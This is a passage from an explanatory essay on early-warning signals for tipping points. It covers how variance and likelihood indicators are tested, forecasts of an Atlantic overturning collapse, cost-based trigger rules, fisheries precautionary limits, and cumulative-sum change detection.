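| Record | Readings | False alarms at a 90% hit rate: variance | False alarms at a 90% hit rate: likelihood | Hits at a 5% false-alarm rate: variance | Hits at a 5% false-alarm rate: likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population in a worsening environment | 40 | 49% | 55% | 25% | 61% |
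| Water fleas in a laboratory tank | 16 | 81% | 35% | 5% | 34% |
| Antarctic ice core before a glaciation | 121 | 93% | 0% | 5% | 100% |

For the water fleas, a variance alarm that catches 90 percent of approaching transitions also sounds in 81 percent of safe periods, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. If the odds of an approaching transition were 1 to 49 before the alarm, they are about 1 to 44 after it. For the ice core, the alarm sounds slightly more often in safe periods than before transitions. Autocorrelation also performed close to chance on both records.

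The likelihood method did much better overall, but on the simulated population it gave more false alarms than variance at the 90 percent hit rate. Its perfect score on the ice core means only that it distinguished the two fitted models without error in 1,000 artificial records. If the real climate followed neither model, the true error rate could be much higher. Boettiger and Hastings call their whole comparison a "best-case scenario" for this reason.

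### The prosecutor's fallacy

Published results are far more favorable. Dakos and colleagues reviewed 229 papers that had applied early warnings to real data between 2004 and 2023. About 68 percent reported success, 3.4 percent reported failure, and the rest had mixed or inconclusive results. The reviewers advise caution because journals favor positive results and because most of the studies examined systems already known to have tipped.

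Boettiger and Hastings address that second problem in another paper, *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012). The name comes from a criminal trial in California in which an expert witness calculated that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The jury convicted a man who matched it, but the state's Supreme Court reversed the verdict in 1968. The chance that an innocent person matches the description is different from the chance that a matching person is innocent, and among millions of people, several may match.

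Testing an indicator only on past collapses is a similar mistake. Such a test includes no safe periods, so it can measure the hit rate but not the false-alarm rate, and an alarm that always sounded would get a perfect score.

Choosing systems because they collapsed also creates false signals. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They held every condition constant, so the population was never approaching a tipping point, but 266 of the simulated populations collapsed by chance. Just before these collapses, variance and autocorrelation rose much more often than in the simulations as a whole. A population with a strong pull back to its normal size can only collapse through a quick run of chance declines. That run looks like high autocorrelation, and it also raises the variance because it takes the population far from its average.

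Boettiger and Hastings argue that the collapse of these populations does not make the warning correct, because collapse is still unlikely when the alarm sounds. Most populations that wander this far are pulled back. The signal also comes from the escape itself, so it leaves hardly any lead time. With their likelihood method, they found no approach to a tipping point in any of the 266 cases, though they do not claim that the method is immune to the bias.

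The remedy is to also test the indicators on systems that survived. Experiments with replicates, such as the one with the treated hives, include survivors automatically, but this is much harder to do for a system that exists only once.

### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north near the surface and returns colder water south at depth. Fresh water from rain and melting ice makes the northern surface water lighter, so less of it sinks. A weaker circulation then brings less salt north, which makes the water there lighter still. Because of this feedback, the circulation may have a tipping point.

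The evidence from models on the first of the three questions is fairly strong. According to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, ocean and climate models of every level of complexity can produce an abrupt and irreversible weakening if modelers add enough fresh water. This doesn't show how close the real ocean is to that point. The models agree that the circulation will weaken until 2100, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) found in its Sixth Assessment Report that none of the latest generation shows an abrupt collapse this century. It had only medium confidence in this, down from high confidence previously. Some researchers think the models make the circulation too stable, while others have recently found new mechanisms that would help stabilize it.

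The data are much weaker. Continuous measurements of the Atlantic overturning circulation began in 2004. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic* cites an estimate that detecting a decline with 90 percent confidence takes 29 to 67 years of measurements, which means waiting until between 2033 and 2071. Critical slowing down may take longer to detect. In *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014) found up to 250 years of warning in a detailed climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

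Researchers therefore use sea surface temperature records, which go back much further, as a stand-in for the flow. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) used them to make the best-known forecast of a collapse. They took temperatures from 1870 to 2020 in the subpolar gyre, a region of the North Atlantic south of Greenland, and subtracted twice the global average warming to isolate the effect of the circulation. Variance and autocorrelation, calculated in 50-year windows, rose above their normal range from around 1970.

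To estimate a date, they assumed that the circulation follows the simplest equation for a system with a tipping point, and that the stress on it began to rise in 1924 and has grown at a constant rate since. The equation gives a recovery rate for each level of stress, so they could extend this trend to the year when the recovery rate reaches zero. Their best estimate was 2065, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2037 to 2109. In their preprint three months earlier, the estimate was 2057, with an interval of 2034 to 2128.

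The interval comes from 1,000 simulations of the fitted model, so it covers random variation but not errors in the model or in the temperature correction. When Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted the global warming once, as earlier researchers had done, instead of twice, the best estimate moved to 2123, which is outside the original interval, and the new interval was 2075 to 2288. They prefer the factor of two because it agrees best with more direct estimates of the flow from 1957 to 2004, and they hold that their overall conclusion survives either way. That may well be true of the conclusion that the system is moving toward a tipping point, but the estimated date depends heavily on the correction.

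The forecast also shows that a long window leaves little lead time. Under its estimates, a 50-year window can reliably show higher variance once its midpoint is within about 59 years of the tipping point. But the window's data are complete only 25 years after the midpoint, so the warning would come about 34 years before the tipping point. In the last 20 years or so before that point, the average wait for a random fluctuation to tip the circulation is shorter than the window, so the circulation could well tip early.

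In 2024 Ben-Yami, Morr, Bathiany and Boers replied with *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*, which examines uncertainty in the data and the models. The argument over the temperature record has continued since. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) and *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) reach nearly opposite conclusions, as their titles show. If researchers cannot agree on whether the circulation has weakened at all, a trigger that depends on small changes in its fluctuations has a weak basis.

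#### Indicators based on physics

Some researchers derive indicators from the mechanism of a collapse instead of from general statistics. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) added fresh water to a detailed climate model until the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) collapsed. They found that the amount of fresh water the circulation carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic reaches a minimum before the collapse. There is a physical reason to expect this quantity to matter, because it is closely connected to the salt feedback. They concluded that the circulation is on its way to tipping, based on estimates for the present-day ocean that combine observations with a model. In the same simulation, the results from variance and autocorrelation depended on which years they analyzed.

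A second physical indicator is the path of the Gulf Stream. In a high-resolution ocean simulation described in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026), the current shifted 219 kilometers north near Cape Hatteras within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Satellites have recorded a significant northward trend there since 1993. This is indirect evidence that the circulation is weakening, but a gradual drift is a much less specific sign than the sudden jump in the simulation.

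Physical indicators avoid some of the sampling problem, because a change in a level is easier to measure than a change in how fluctuations behave. But each of these two indicators comes from a single model's simulated collapse, which does not show how often the same signal would appear in an ocean that was not about to tip.

Nobody can answer this third question for the Atlantic from observations. As *Memory operator ensembles indicate proximity to criticality in simulated AMOC transitions* (2026) points out, no one has ever observed a transition in the Atlantic circulation, so researchers can test methods only on simulations with known outcomes. Some of those tests have gone badly. In *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026), the classical indicators, including variance, tended to rise both in simulated circulations that tipped because conditions changed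 too fast and in others that weakened and then recovered.

#### What follows for action

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen call their result "worrisome" and conclude that governments should cut greenhouse gas emissions quickly and monitor the flow directly. Ben-Yami and colleagues conclude that historical data cannot be used to estimate a date. These positions are compatible because the date could be earlier than estimated as well as later, so uncertainty about it is no reason to delay cutting emissions. The IPCC's finding is no reason to delay either, since medium confidence leaves a real chance of being wrong about something very damaging.

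The reply does give a good reason not to build a trigger on the forecast. Suppose a government had decided to start emergency measures once the estimated tipping date was less than 40 years away. If its scientists subtracted global warming twice, the estimated date would be 2065, which is 39 years from 2026, so the measures would already have started. If they subtracted it once, the measures would not start until 2083. The timing would therefore depend on a technical choice that most officials have never heard of. For the Atlantic, it is better to justify emission cuts by the size of the risk and use the indicators to decide where to spend more on monitoring.

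### A test procedure

A designer can guard against most of these failures by fixing the test before seeing any results.

The test needs records from safe periods, when no transition followed, as well as from real approaches to a transition. The records should be the same length and come from the same kind of instrument, and they should be chosen without regard to which systems later showed a signal. If there are too few real safe periods, the designer can fit a stable model to the data and generate several hundred artificial records from it. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend artificial records that keep the autocorrelation of the original, because these also correct for the overlap between windows. Real records are still preferable, since artificial ones contain only the kinds of noise that the designer thought to include and can miss others, such as the disturbance when someone handles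 the sensor in a hive.

The number of cases limits what the test can prove. To be 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 10 percent, a designer needs at least 29 independent safe cases without a single false alarm. If an alarm catches four collapses out of four, the designer can conclude only that its hit rate is probably above 47 percent. Bank regulators can at least test their main indicator, the credit gap, on past banking crises in many countries.

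At each past date, the test should use only the data available at the time. Much of the usual data preparation breaks this rule without anyone noticing. Averaging the readings on both sides of a date, fitting a trend line to the whole record and using later corrections to old measurements all bring in data from after that date. An indicator value calculated over a window should be dated to the end of the window rather than the middle, which for a 50-year window is 25 years later. An uncertain transition date can also make late signals look like warnings. In the hive study, nobody knew exactly when each colony died, so Proverbio and colleagues counted any signal before the recorded collapse as a hit. Some of those hits may have come from hives that were already empty.

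The designer has to choose the indicator, the window and the trigger value using one group of cases, then score the finished alarm once on the others. All the data from one system must be in the same group. Thousands of temperature readings from one hive are still one case, and if half of them are in each group, an alarm will score better for being fitted to that particular hive.

Finally, the designer should write down what would count as failure. A reasonable rule is to reject the indicator if, on the cases held back, any of these is true:

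- At the hit rate the trigger needs, the false-alarm rate is higher than the cost of false alarms allows.
- It does no better than a plain measurement of the system's state, such as the average temperature of a hive or the size of a fish stock.
- Its alarms typically leave less time than people need to confirm the reading and decide what to do.
- The verdict changes when somebody makes another defensible choice of window, trend correction or stand-in measurement.

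The second condition is easy to overlook. Slowing down is attractive because it should work without detailed knowledge of the system, but in the hives, average temperature did better than either variance or autocorrelation and requires no extra computation.

When there are no past transitions, the held-back cases have to come from simulations. These should use models that played no part in designing the indicator, and should include runs in which the system comes under stress and recovers. For example, an indicator found in one model's simulated collapse of the Atlantic circulation should be tested on runs from other models, including some in which the circulation weakens without collapsing. Passing such a test is some evidence that the indicator works, but the test measures error rates in the models, and the real error rates could be much worse.

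## Setting the trigger value from the costs of error

Once an indicator has passed its tests, the designer must still choose a trigger value, which corresponds to a point on the ROC curve. With the invented indicator described earlier, lowering the trigger value from 1.0 to 0.5 caught 3 more approaches in 1,000 periods and added 146 false alarms. The change is worthwhile only if a missed transition costs more than about 49 false alarms. The best trigger value depends on those two costs and on the base rate, and a short calculation gives it.

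### The expected-cost rule

Let F be the cost of a false alarm, including the money spent, the disruption and any damage to trust in the next alarm. Let M be the extra loss from missing a transition that action would have averted, over and above what the action would have cost. Suppose the evidence puts the probability of an approaching transition at p. Sounding the alarm wastes F with probability 1 − p, and staying silent loses M with probability p. The alarm is the cheaper choice when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, which means when

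p > F/(F + M).

If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the alarm should sound whenever the probability of tipping is above 1/51, or about 2 percent.

Most indicators give a reading instead of a probability. For a base rate b, the odds before the reading are b/(1 − b). Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it, which have to exceed F/M. The alarm should therefore sound when

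likelihood ratio > ((1 − b)/b) × (F/M).

This rule selects one point on the ROC curve, because the slope of the curve at each trigger value equals the likelihood ratio of a reading at that value. The evidence required is stronger when transitions are rarer and weaker when they are more harmful. The rule covers a single decision based on one reading, so it is not enough on its own when data keep arriving.

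M shrinks if the action only partly works. Suppose the action costs C, the transition would do damage D, and the action averts it with probability e. Then F = C and M = eD − C, and the alarm should sound when p exceeds C/(eD). With C = 1 and D = 51, the trigger value is about 2 percent if the action always works, 4 percent if it works half the time and 20 percent if it works one time in ten. If eD is less than C, the action is not worth taking even when the transition is certain. Early action usually works better than late action, so the designer should use the value of e for the lead time the trigger gives.

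### A worked example

Take a base rate of 5 percent, with F = 1 and M = 50. The alarm should sound when the likelihood ratio exceeds 19/50, or 0.38. In safe periods the readings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and before a transition they follow the same curve with mean d. The likelihood ratio of a reading x is then e^(dx − d²/2), and it equals 0.38 at

x = d/2 − 0.97/d.

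The expected loss per period is the false-alarm rate times 0.95 × F, plus the miss rate times 0.05 × M. Always acting costs 0.95 and never acting costs 2.5. The best trigger values give these results:

| Distance d between the means | Trigger value | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Share of alarms that are true | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.69 | 95% | 99% | 5% | 0.94 |
| 1 | −0.47 | 68% | 93% | 7% | 0.82 |
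| 2 | 0.52 | 30% | 93% | 14% | 0.46 |
| 3 | 1.18 | 12% | 97% | 30% | 0.20 |

If the indicator's means in safe and dangerous periods are one standard deviation apart, the best possible rule raises an alarm in two-thirds of safe periods, and 93 percent of its alarms are false. Its expected cost is still lower than that of always acting, but only by 0.13. When the stakes are high and the indicator is weak, the best trigger comes close to always acting.

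The reason is that the base rate of 5 percent is already above the 2 percent at which action becomes worthwhile. People should therefore be acting before anyone reads the indicator, and it is useful only for deciding when they can safely stop. A weak indicator rarely lowers the estimated probability below 2 percent, so it rarely justifies stopping.

The variance alarm that Boettiger and Hastings tested on water fleas had a 90 percent hit rate and an 81 percent false-alarm rate. When the alarm does not sound, the probability of a transition falls from 5 percent to 2.7 percent, which is still too high to stand down. At these costs, following the alarm would give an expected loss of 1.02, which is worse than always acting.

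The common instinct to wait until a transition is more likely than not would require a likelihood ratio of 19 in this example. With the means one standard deviation apart, the alarm would then detect fewer than 1 percent of approaches, and the expected loss would be 2.48, about the same as with no alarm. Even with the means three standard deviations apart, the alarm would miss 30 percent of approaches, and the expected loss would be 0.76 instead of 0.20.

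### How economists weigh the two errors

Economists who try to predict financial crises write this trade-off as a loss function, a formula that adds up the two kinds of error using weights that reflect the policymaker's priorities. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, used one to judge 89 indicators of costly booms in property and share prices in 18 countries. Their loss is

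L = θ × miss rate + (1 − θ) × false-alarm rate,

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on misses. Never signalling gives a loss of θ, and always signalling gives 1 − θ. An indicator is useful only if it does better than the smaller of these. Alessi and Detken found that their best indicators passed this test as long as the weights were fairly balanced. With very unequal weights, always or never signalling is hard to beat, as in the worked example.

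Many earlier studies had chosen the trigger value with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate. *Operationalising the countercyclical capital buffer* (2014), a study of all 28 countries then in the European Union, points out that this ratio is often lowest where the alarm rarely sounds. For the invented indicator with 20 approaches in 1,000 periods, the ratio falls from 0.37 at a trigger value of 0.5 to 0.07 at a trigger value of 2.0, where the alarm misses 14 of the 20 approaches.

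Sarlin (2013), in *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems*, proposed that the loss should also take account of how rare crises are. His version counts each error as a share of all periods:

L = m × (missed periods/all periods) + (1 − m) × (false alarms/all periods).

In the notation used here, the weight m on a miss is M/(F + M), so the alarm should sound when the probability of a crisis exceeds 1 − m. For M = 50 and F = 1, m is 0.98, so the trigger value is a probability of 0.02.

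The two loss functions lead to the same trigger value if

θ = mb/(mb + (1 − m)(1 − b)).

In the worked example, m = 0.98 corresponds to θ = 0.72. Turning the formula around gives the cost ratio implied by a choice of θ:

M/F = (θ/(1 − θ)) × ((1 − b)/b).

| Weight θ | M/F at a base rate of 2% | M/F at a base rate of 5% | M/F at a base rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 | 8 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 19 | 4 |
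| 0.7 | 114 | 44 | 9 |

At a base rate of 5 percent, a θ of 0.5 treats one missed period as being as bad as 19 false alarms, even though 0.5 sounds neutral. Alessi and Detken thought a θ below 0.5 was realistic for central bankers, because they can soften a crash with low interest rates and emergency loans and would face public anger for ending a boom on a false alarm. At that base rate, a central banker with a θ of 0.3 still treats a missed period as about eight times as bad as a false alarm. The European study assumed that θ was at least 0.5 after the global financial crisis.

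Alessi and Detken (2014) objected in a published reply to Sarlin, *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, that including the base rate makes the result too sensitive to small changes in the weight, and that the method is hard to use for policy. The worked example shows this sensitivity. With the means one standard deviation apart, raising the weight m from 0.90 to 0.98 moves the best false-alarm rate from 11 percent to 67 percent, and few officials could say with confidence which of those two weights is theirs.

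But that change in m is larger than it looks. It raises M/F from 9 to 49 and θ from 0.32 to 0.72. Sarlin's approach is better for a designer, because a fixed θ gives each miss more weight whenever transitions become rarer, which nobody is likely to intend. The practical objection goes away if the designer asks officials how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, and calculates m from the answer.

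### Trigger values fitted to past data

A designer who knows the weight m can choose the trigger value in two ways. The usual way is to try every value on past data and keep the one with the lowest loss. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, argue instead for fixing the trigger at a probability of 1 − m.

Their proof assumes a model that gives correct probabilities. Let f(p) describe how often each probability p occurs, and let the alarm sound above λ. The loss is

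L(λ) = m ∫₀^λ p f(p) dp + (1 − m) ∫_λ^1 (1 − p) f(p) dp.

Raising λ slightly silences the alarm in periods whose probability is just λ. This adds mλf(λ) to the loss from misses and takes (1 − m)(1 − λ)f(λ) off the loss from false alarms. The two balance when λ = 1 − m. Since f(λ) cancels, the answer does not depend on how informative the model is. (One sentence of the paper swaps the two weights, but its table of costs and its formula both give a miss the weight m.)

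A trigger value fitted to past data also reflects the noise in those data. In *Optimizing Policymakers' Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction* (2021), Sarlin and von Schweinitz re-estimated a model of financial crises in 28 countries every quarter from 2005 to 2009, using only the data available at the time. With m = 0.8, the alarm should sound at an estimated risk of 20 percent. The fitted value varied between about 13 and 28 percent, with no clear link to how often crises were occurring. A country whose estimated risk stayed at 20 percent could have moved in and out of alarm without any change in its economy.

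In simulations where crises had nothing to do with the indicators, no trigger value could be useful, but fitting one still produced an apparent benefit on the data used for the fit. This apparent benefit fell from 0.055 with 100 observations to 0.003 with 10,000.

The evidence that preset values do better on new data is weaker. The 2017 paper reported an improvement, while the published version claims only "similar or better" performance. Its results for the quarters after 2005 were these:

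| Weight m on a miss | Loss with a fitted trigger value | Loss with a preset trigger value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.137 | 0.131 |
| 0.50 | 0.262 | 0.271 |
| 0.80 | 0.212 | 0.190 |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.056 |

The preset value performed better at two weights and worse at the other two. In simulations it performed better slightly more than half the time, and the average gain was mostly too small to be statistically significant. The main reasons to use it are therefore that it is stable and that officials can explain where it came from.

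Neither method did well in absolute terms. Crises were much more common after 2005 than in the earlier data, and at every weight, either always signalling or never signalling would have done better than the model. At m = 0.8, always signalling would have given a loss of 0.107, about half that of either method.

A preset trigger value also depends on accurate probabilities. If crises come in clusters, a model can badly misjudge their probability, and an alarm set at 20 percent will then sound at the wrong times. The designer should check that transitions followed about one in ten of the model's 10 percent readings. This check is very hard for the low probabilities that matter when M is large. To be 95 percent confident that the true chance behind a "2 percent" reading is no higher than 2 percent, the designer needs about 150 independent cases with that reading and no transition in any of them.

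Another method, from Sarlin and von Schweinitz, builds the weights into the estimation. Each pre-crisis period has weight m and each calm period has weight 1 − m, and the alarm sounds when the model's output passes 50 percent. This method did slightly better than a preset trigger value when misses had a high weight. But its output is no longer a probability, so people with different priorities cannot share one model.

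### When people disagree about the cost of a miss

The expected-cost rule needs a value for M, and people's estimates of it can differ by a factor of ten or more, but this may not affect the decision. If F = 1 and estimates of M run from 10 to 200, the trigger value ranges from 9 percent down to 0.5 percent. Everyone should then agree to act at a probability of 15 percent and to wait at 0.2 percent.

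Between those limits, underestimating M is usually worse than overestimating it. In the worked example with the means one standard deviation apart, if the true M is 50, the expected loss is 0.82 when the designer sets M correctly, 2.03 when they set it at 5, and 0.95 when they set it at 500. Overestimating M never produces a larger expected loss than always acting, but underestimating it can produce a loss nearly as large as never acting. This asymmetry depends on F being modest and well known.

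Part of the disagreement arises because the two errors harm different people. Alessi and Detken describe central bankers who would be blamed personally for a false alarm, while a missed crisis would hurt everyone. They add that even a correct alarm can bring criticism, since nobody sees the crisis that did not happen. An official's own costs are therefore a poor guide to F and M, and a trigger meant to protect the public should use the public's costs.

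Treating M as infinite gives no guidance on which catastrophes to act against. As M grows without limit, the trigger value F/(F + M) falls to zero, and the alarm should always sound, whatever the indicator reads. Some people hold that a catastrophe such as human extinction is so bad that no finite M can represent it, but the same reasoning would require action against every imaginable catastrophe, however far-fetched.

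It also ignores the risks of the action itself. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to save an ice sheet, for example, might disrupt the rains that millions of farmers depend on. Suppose the action has a probability r of causing a disaster as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. Acting then pays only if

p > C/(eD) + r/e.

The trigger value never falls below r/e, however large D becomes. If the action works half the time (e = 0.5) and has a 1 percent chance of causing an equal disaster (r = 0.01), it is not worth taking unless the probability of a transition is at least 2 percent. So when the stakes are unlimited on both sides, the right trigger value depends only on these two probabilities.

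### Rules that do not need an agreed cost

Several other rules let a designer set the trigger value without settling on one value of M.

Under minimax regret, the designer picks the rule whose largest regret over the plausible range of M is smallest. A rule's regret is its loss minus the loss of the best rule for the true M. Suppose M could be anything from 5 to 500 in the worked example, with the means one standard deviation apart. The best rule for M = 5 has a regret of 19 if M is actually 500. Always acting has a largest regret of 0.72, at M = 5. The minimax-regret rule has a false-alarm rate of 81 percent and a largest regret of 0.55. This method ignores how plausible each value of M is, so the result depends on the ends of the range. If the range has no upper end, the rule is again to always act.

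People willing to assign probabilities to M can instead average over its possible values. For any given trigger value, the expected loss is linear in M, so only the mean of M matters. If 5, 50 and 500 are equally likely, the mean is 185 and the best false-alarm rate is 96 percent, a result determined largely by the value of 500.

The designer can set **a fixed limit on false alarms**, such as 5 percent of safe periods, and place the trigger value at the reading that 5 percent of safe periods exceed. This requires only records from safe periods, not M or the base rate. It makes sense when an agency can respond to only a limited number of alarms, but it still implies a value for M. In the worked example, a 5 percent limit is the best choice only if a miss is about 6 times as bad as a false alarm when the means are one standard deviation apart, or about 12 times as bad when they are three apart.

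*Operationalising the countercyclical capital buffer* describes a proposal by the economists Borio and Drehmann to keep the noise-to-signal ratio but consider only trigger values that catch at least two-thirds of crises. This minimum stops the ratio from favoring a trigger that never fires. In practice, the chosen trigger can end up catching little more than two-thirds of crises, because the ratio usually keeps improving as the hit rate falls.

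**A fixed risk of crossing.** People agree on the largest probability of a transition that they will tolerate, such as 5 percent, and act whenever the estimated probability exceeds it. By the expected-cost rule, a 5 percent limit is right if a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm.

The table compares these rules in the worked example if the true value of M is 50. Each cell lists the false-alarm rate, the hit rate and the expected loss, in that order.

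| Rule | Means 1 standard deviation apart | Means 3 standard deviations apart |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost with M = 50 | 68%, 93%, 0.82 | 12%, 97%, 0.20 |
| Minimax regret, M from 5 to 500 | 81%, 97%, 0.85 | 20%, 98%, 0.23 |
| False-alarm rate of 5% | 5%, 26%, 1.90 | 5%, 91%, 0.27 |
| Hit rate of two-thirds | 28%, 67%, 1.10 | 1%, 67%, 0.84 |
| Act above a 5% probability | 31%, 69%, 1.06 | 7%, 93%, 0.23 |
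| Always act | 100%, 100%, 0.95 | 100%, 100%, 0.95 |

With the good indicator, every rule comes close to the best result except the one that is set to catch only two-thirds of transitions. With the weak indicator, only the expected-cost and minimax-regret rules beat acting all the time. The 5 percent limit on false alarms, which many scientists would choose out of habit, does worst.

### A fixed risk of crossing in fisheries

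Fisheries scientists have for years set a fixed maximum risk of crossing a threshold. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on catches in the Northeast Atlantic, sets a limit for each fish stock called Blim, the weight of spawning fish below which the stock's ability to reproduce is likely to suffer. Under its *Criteria for defining multi-annual plans as precautionary*, ICES judges a fishing plan by the probability that the stock will fall below this limit. The usual maximum is 5 percent.

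Nobody can count the fish, so scientists estimate the stock with some error. They therefore use a higher trigger value, called Bpa. Magnusson, in *Bpa from Blim*, gives the formula:

Bpa = Blim × exp(1.645 s),

where s is the standard error of the logarithm of the estimated stock. On a bell curve, 5 percent of values lie more than 1.645 standard errors below the mean. An estimate at or above Bpa therefore means that people can be at least 95 percent sure the true stock is above Blim.

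For s = 0.2, an error of roughly 20 percent, the margin is exp(0.329) − 1, or 39 percent, so a stock with a Blim of 100,000 tonnes has a Bpa of 139,000 tonnes. Halving the error to 0.1 lowers Bpa to 118,000 tonnes, and doubling it to 0.4 raises Bpa to 193,000. Better surveys let people fish a smaller stock safely, which gives the industry a reason to support them. Governments can also use the rule without agreeing on what a collapsed fishery would cost, but it applies the same 5 percent to every stock, however high that cost is.

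The formula accounts for error in the estimate but not for changes in the stock before the advice takes effect. Scientists typically complete an assessment with data up to the previous year and use it to set catches for the following year. A stock shrinking by 10 percent a year loses 19 percent over those two years. To allow for this decline as well, the trigger value would have to be 72 percent above Blim instead of 39 percent.

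Delays like this can push the risk above the 5 percent limit. For most stocks, ICES uses a simulation program to find the fishing rate that gives the largest long-term catch, then lowers that rate if necessary to keep the risk of falling below Blim under 5 percent. Winker, Cardinale and colleagues (2025), in *The ICES MSY approach to reference point estimation is not precautionary*, repeated the calculation for four stocks with a tool that includes the delays and keeps more of the original stock model. At the rates from the ICES program, the risk exceeded 5 percent for three of the four stocks. For the fourth, the risk stayed under 5 percent, but the rate was too high to give the largest catch.

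Four stocks are a small sample, and the second tool is also a simplification. Still, ICES has used the program for about three-quarters of its data-rich stocks, and the finding shows that a 5 percent limit means little if its model leaves out part of the real process. Winker and colleagues also found that cutting fishing to about 60 percent of the supposed best rate would reduce the long-term catch by less than 5 percent. They therefore propose treating the supposed best rate as an upper limit instead of a target. A designer who finds a similar asymmetry can add a generous margin without settling the argument about M.

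### Objections to precaution

Such rules are based on the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. European Union law applies a precautionary approach to fisheries. Some people defend a stronger version of the principle, under which an activity should stop unless someone can show it is safe.

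Critics object that the strong version of the precautionary principle contradicts itself. Banning a pesticide may lead to crop failures, and allowing it may poison rivers. If nobody can prove either choice safe, the principle forbids both. This objection succeeds against any rule that considers only one side's risks. Defenders can reply by comparing the risks of acting and not acting on the same terms, as the formula with r and e does. Precaution then favors action only when delay is the more dangerous choice.

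The Rio version avoids this contradiction but can be criticized as too vague, because it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough or what action to take. Two governments could both claim to follow it while one bans a substance and the other orders another study. A trigger addresses this criticism by specifying the indicator, the trigger value and the action in advance. The 5 percent limit in fisheries may be somewhat arbitrary, but anyone can check whether a plan meets it.

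The precautionary principle adds nothing when people know F, M and the base rate reasonably well, because a large M already gives a low trigger value. When they lack good estimates, they need some default. The principle cannot provide those estimates, but it is useful as a guard against waiting for proof by default. In the worked example, waiting until a transition was more likely than not gave almost the same loss as never acting.

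A society that takes permanent precautions against every serious threat may run out of money, and each new precaution takes resources from others that might save more lives. The expected-cost rule accounts for this only if F includes the benefit the money would have brought elsewhere, which grows as the budget shrinks. A designer can also require that a threat have a plausible mechanism, such as the feedbacks in a shallow lake, before it qualifies for precautions, and can begin with measures that are cheap or easy to undo. These measures have a small F, so they justify a low trigger value even when the evidence is weak and nobody agrees about M.

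## Alarm rules for data that keep arriving

Most monitoring programs take readings for years, so even rare false alarms add up. Suppose an agency sets its trigger value so that a safe month has a 5 percent chance of setting off the alarm. Ten safe years will produce six false alarms on average. If the readings are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^120, or 99.8 percent.

A higher trigger value reduces false alarms but delays the detection of a real change. To bring the ten-year chance of a false alarm down to 5 percent, the monthly false-alarm rate has to fall to 0.043 percent. If safe readings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the trigger value has to rise from 1.64 to 3.33. If the mean then shifts up by one standard deviation, each month has only a 1 percent chance of setting off the alarm, and the average wait is more than eight years.

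This rule is slow because it ignores every reading except the latest. Ten readings in a row at 1.5 would be strong evidence of a change, but none comes near 3.33. *Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces better rules back to factory quality control. In the 1920s and 1930s Walter Shewhart had inspectors raise an alarm when a single measurement fell outside set limits, and E. S. Page later proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements.

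### The cumulative-sum rule

Page's rule uses the logarithm of each reading's likelihood ratio, which is positive if the reading fits a change better than it fits safe conditions and negative otherwise. For a bell curve whose mean shifts from 0 to 1, the log likelihood ratio of a reading x is x − 0.5. The procedure is:

1. Add the log likelihood ratio of the new reading to a running sum.
2. If the sum is below zero, reset it to zero.
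3. Sound the alarm if the sum passes a set height.

In safe periods the additions average −0.5, so the sum keeps returning to zero. After the shift they average +0.5 and the sum climbs. Without the reset, a long quiet period would drive the sum far below zero, and a later change would take much longer to show. Here is an invented run with an alarm height of 5:

| Reading | Log likelihood ratio | Running sum |
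|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 2.6 |
| 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 1.7 | 1.2 | 5.1 (alarm) |

The alarm sounds even though no reading is above 2.1. With this height, false alarms occur about once every 930 readings. A rule based on single readings would need a trigger value of about 3.1 to keep false alarms equally rare.

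Page designed the cumulative sum rule for practical use and did not prove it was the best available. In 1971 Gary Lorden compared rules by their worst-case delay, which assumes that the change comes at the worst moment and after the most misleading readings. He showed that when false alarms are very rare, no rule can do much better than the cumulative sum. George Moustakides later proved that, for any given frequency of false alarms, the cumulative sum has the smallest worst-case delay. Both results assume independent readings and known distributions before and after the change.

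### Rules that use a base rate

Albert Shiryaev took a Bayesian approach in the 1960s. Suppose a change has the same small probability ρ of starting at each reading. The odds that it has already started are then

odds(new) = likelihood ratio × (odds(old) + ρ)/(1 − ρ),

and the alarm sounds when the corresponding probability reaches a trigger value. With ρ at 1 percent, five readings in a row that are each three times as probable after a change would take the probability from zero to 3, 11, 29, 55 and then 79 percent.

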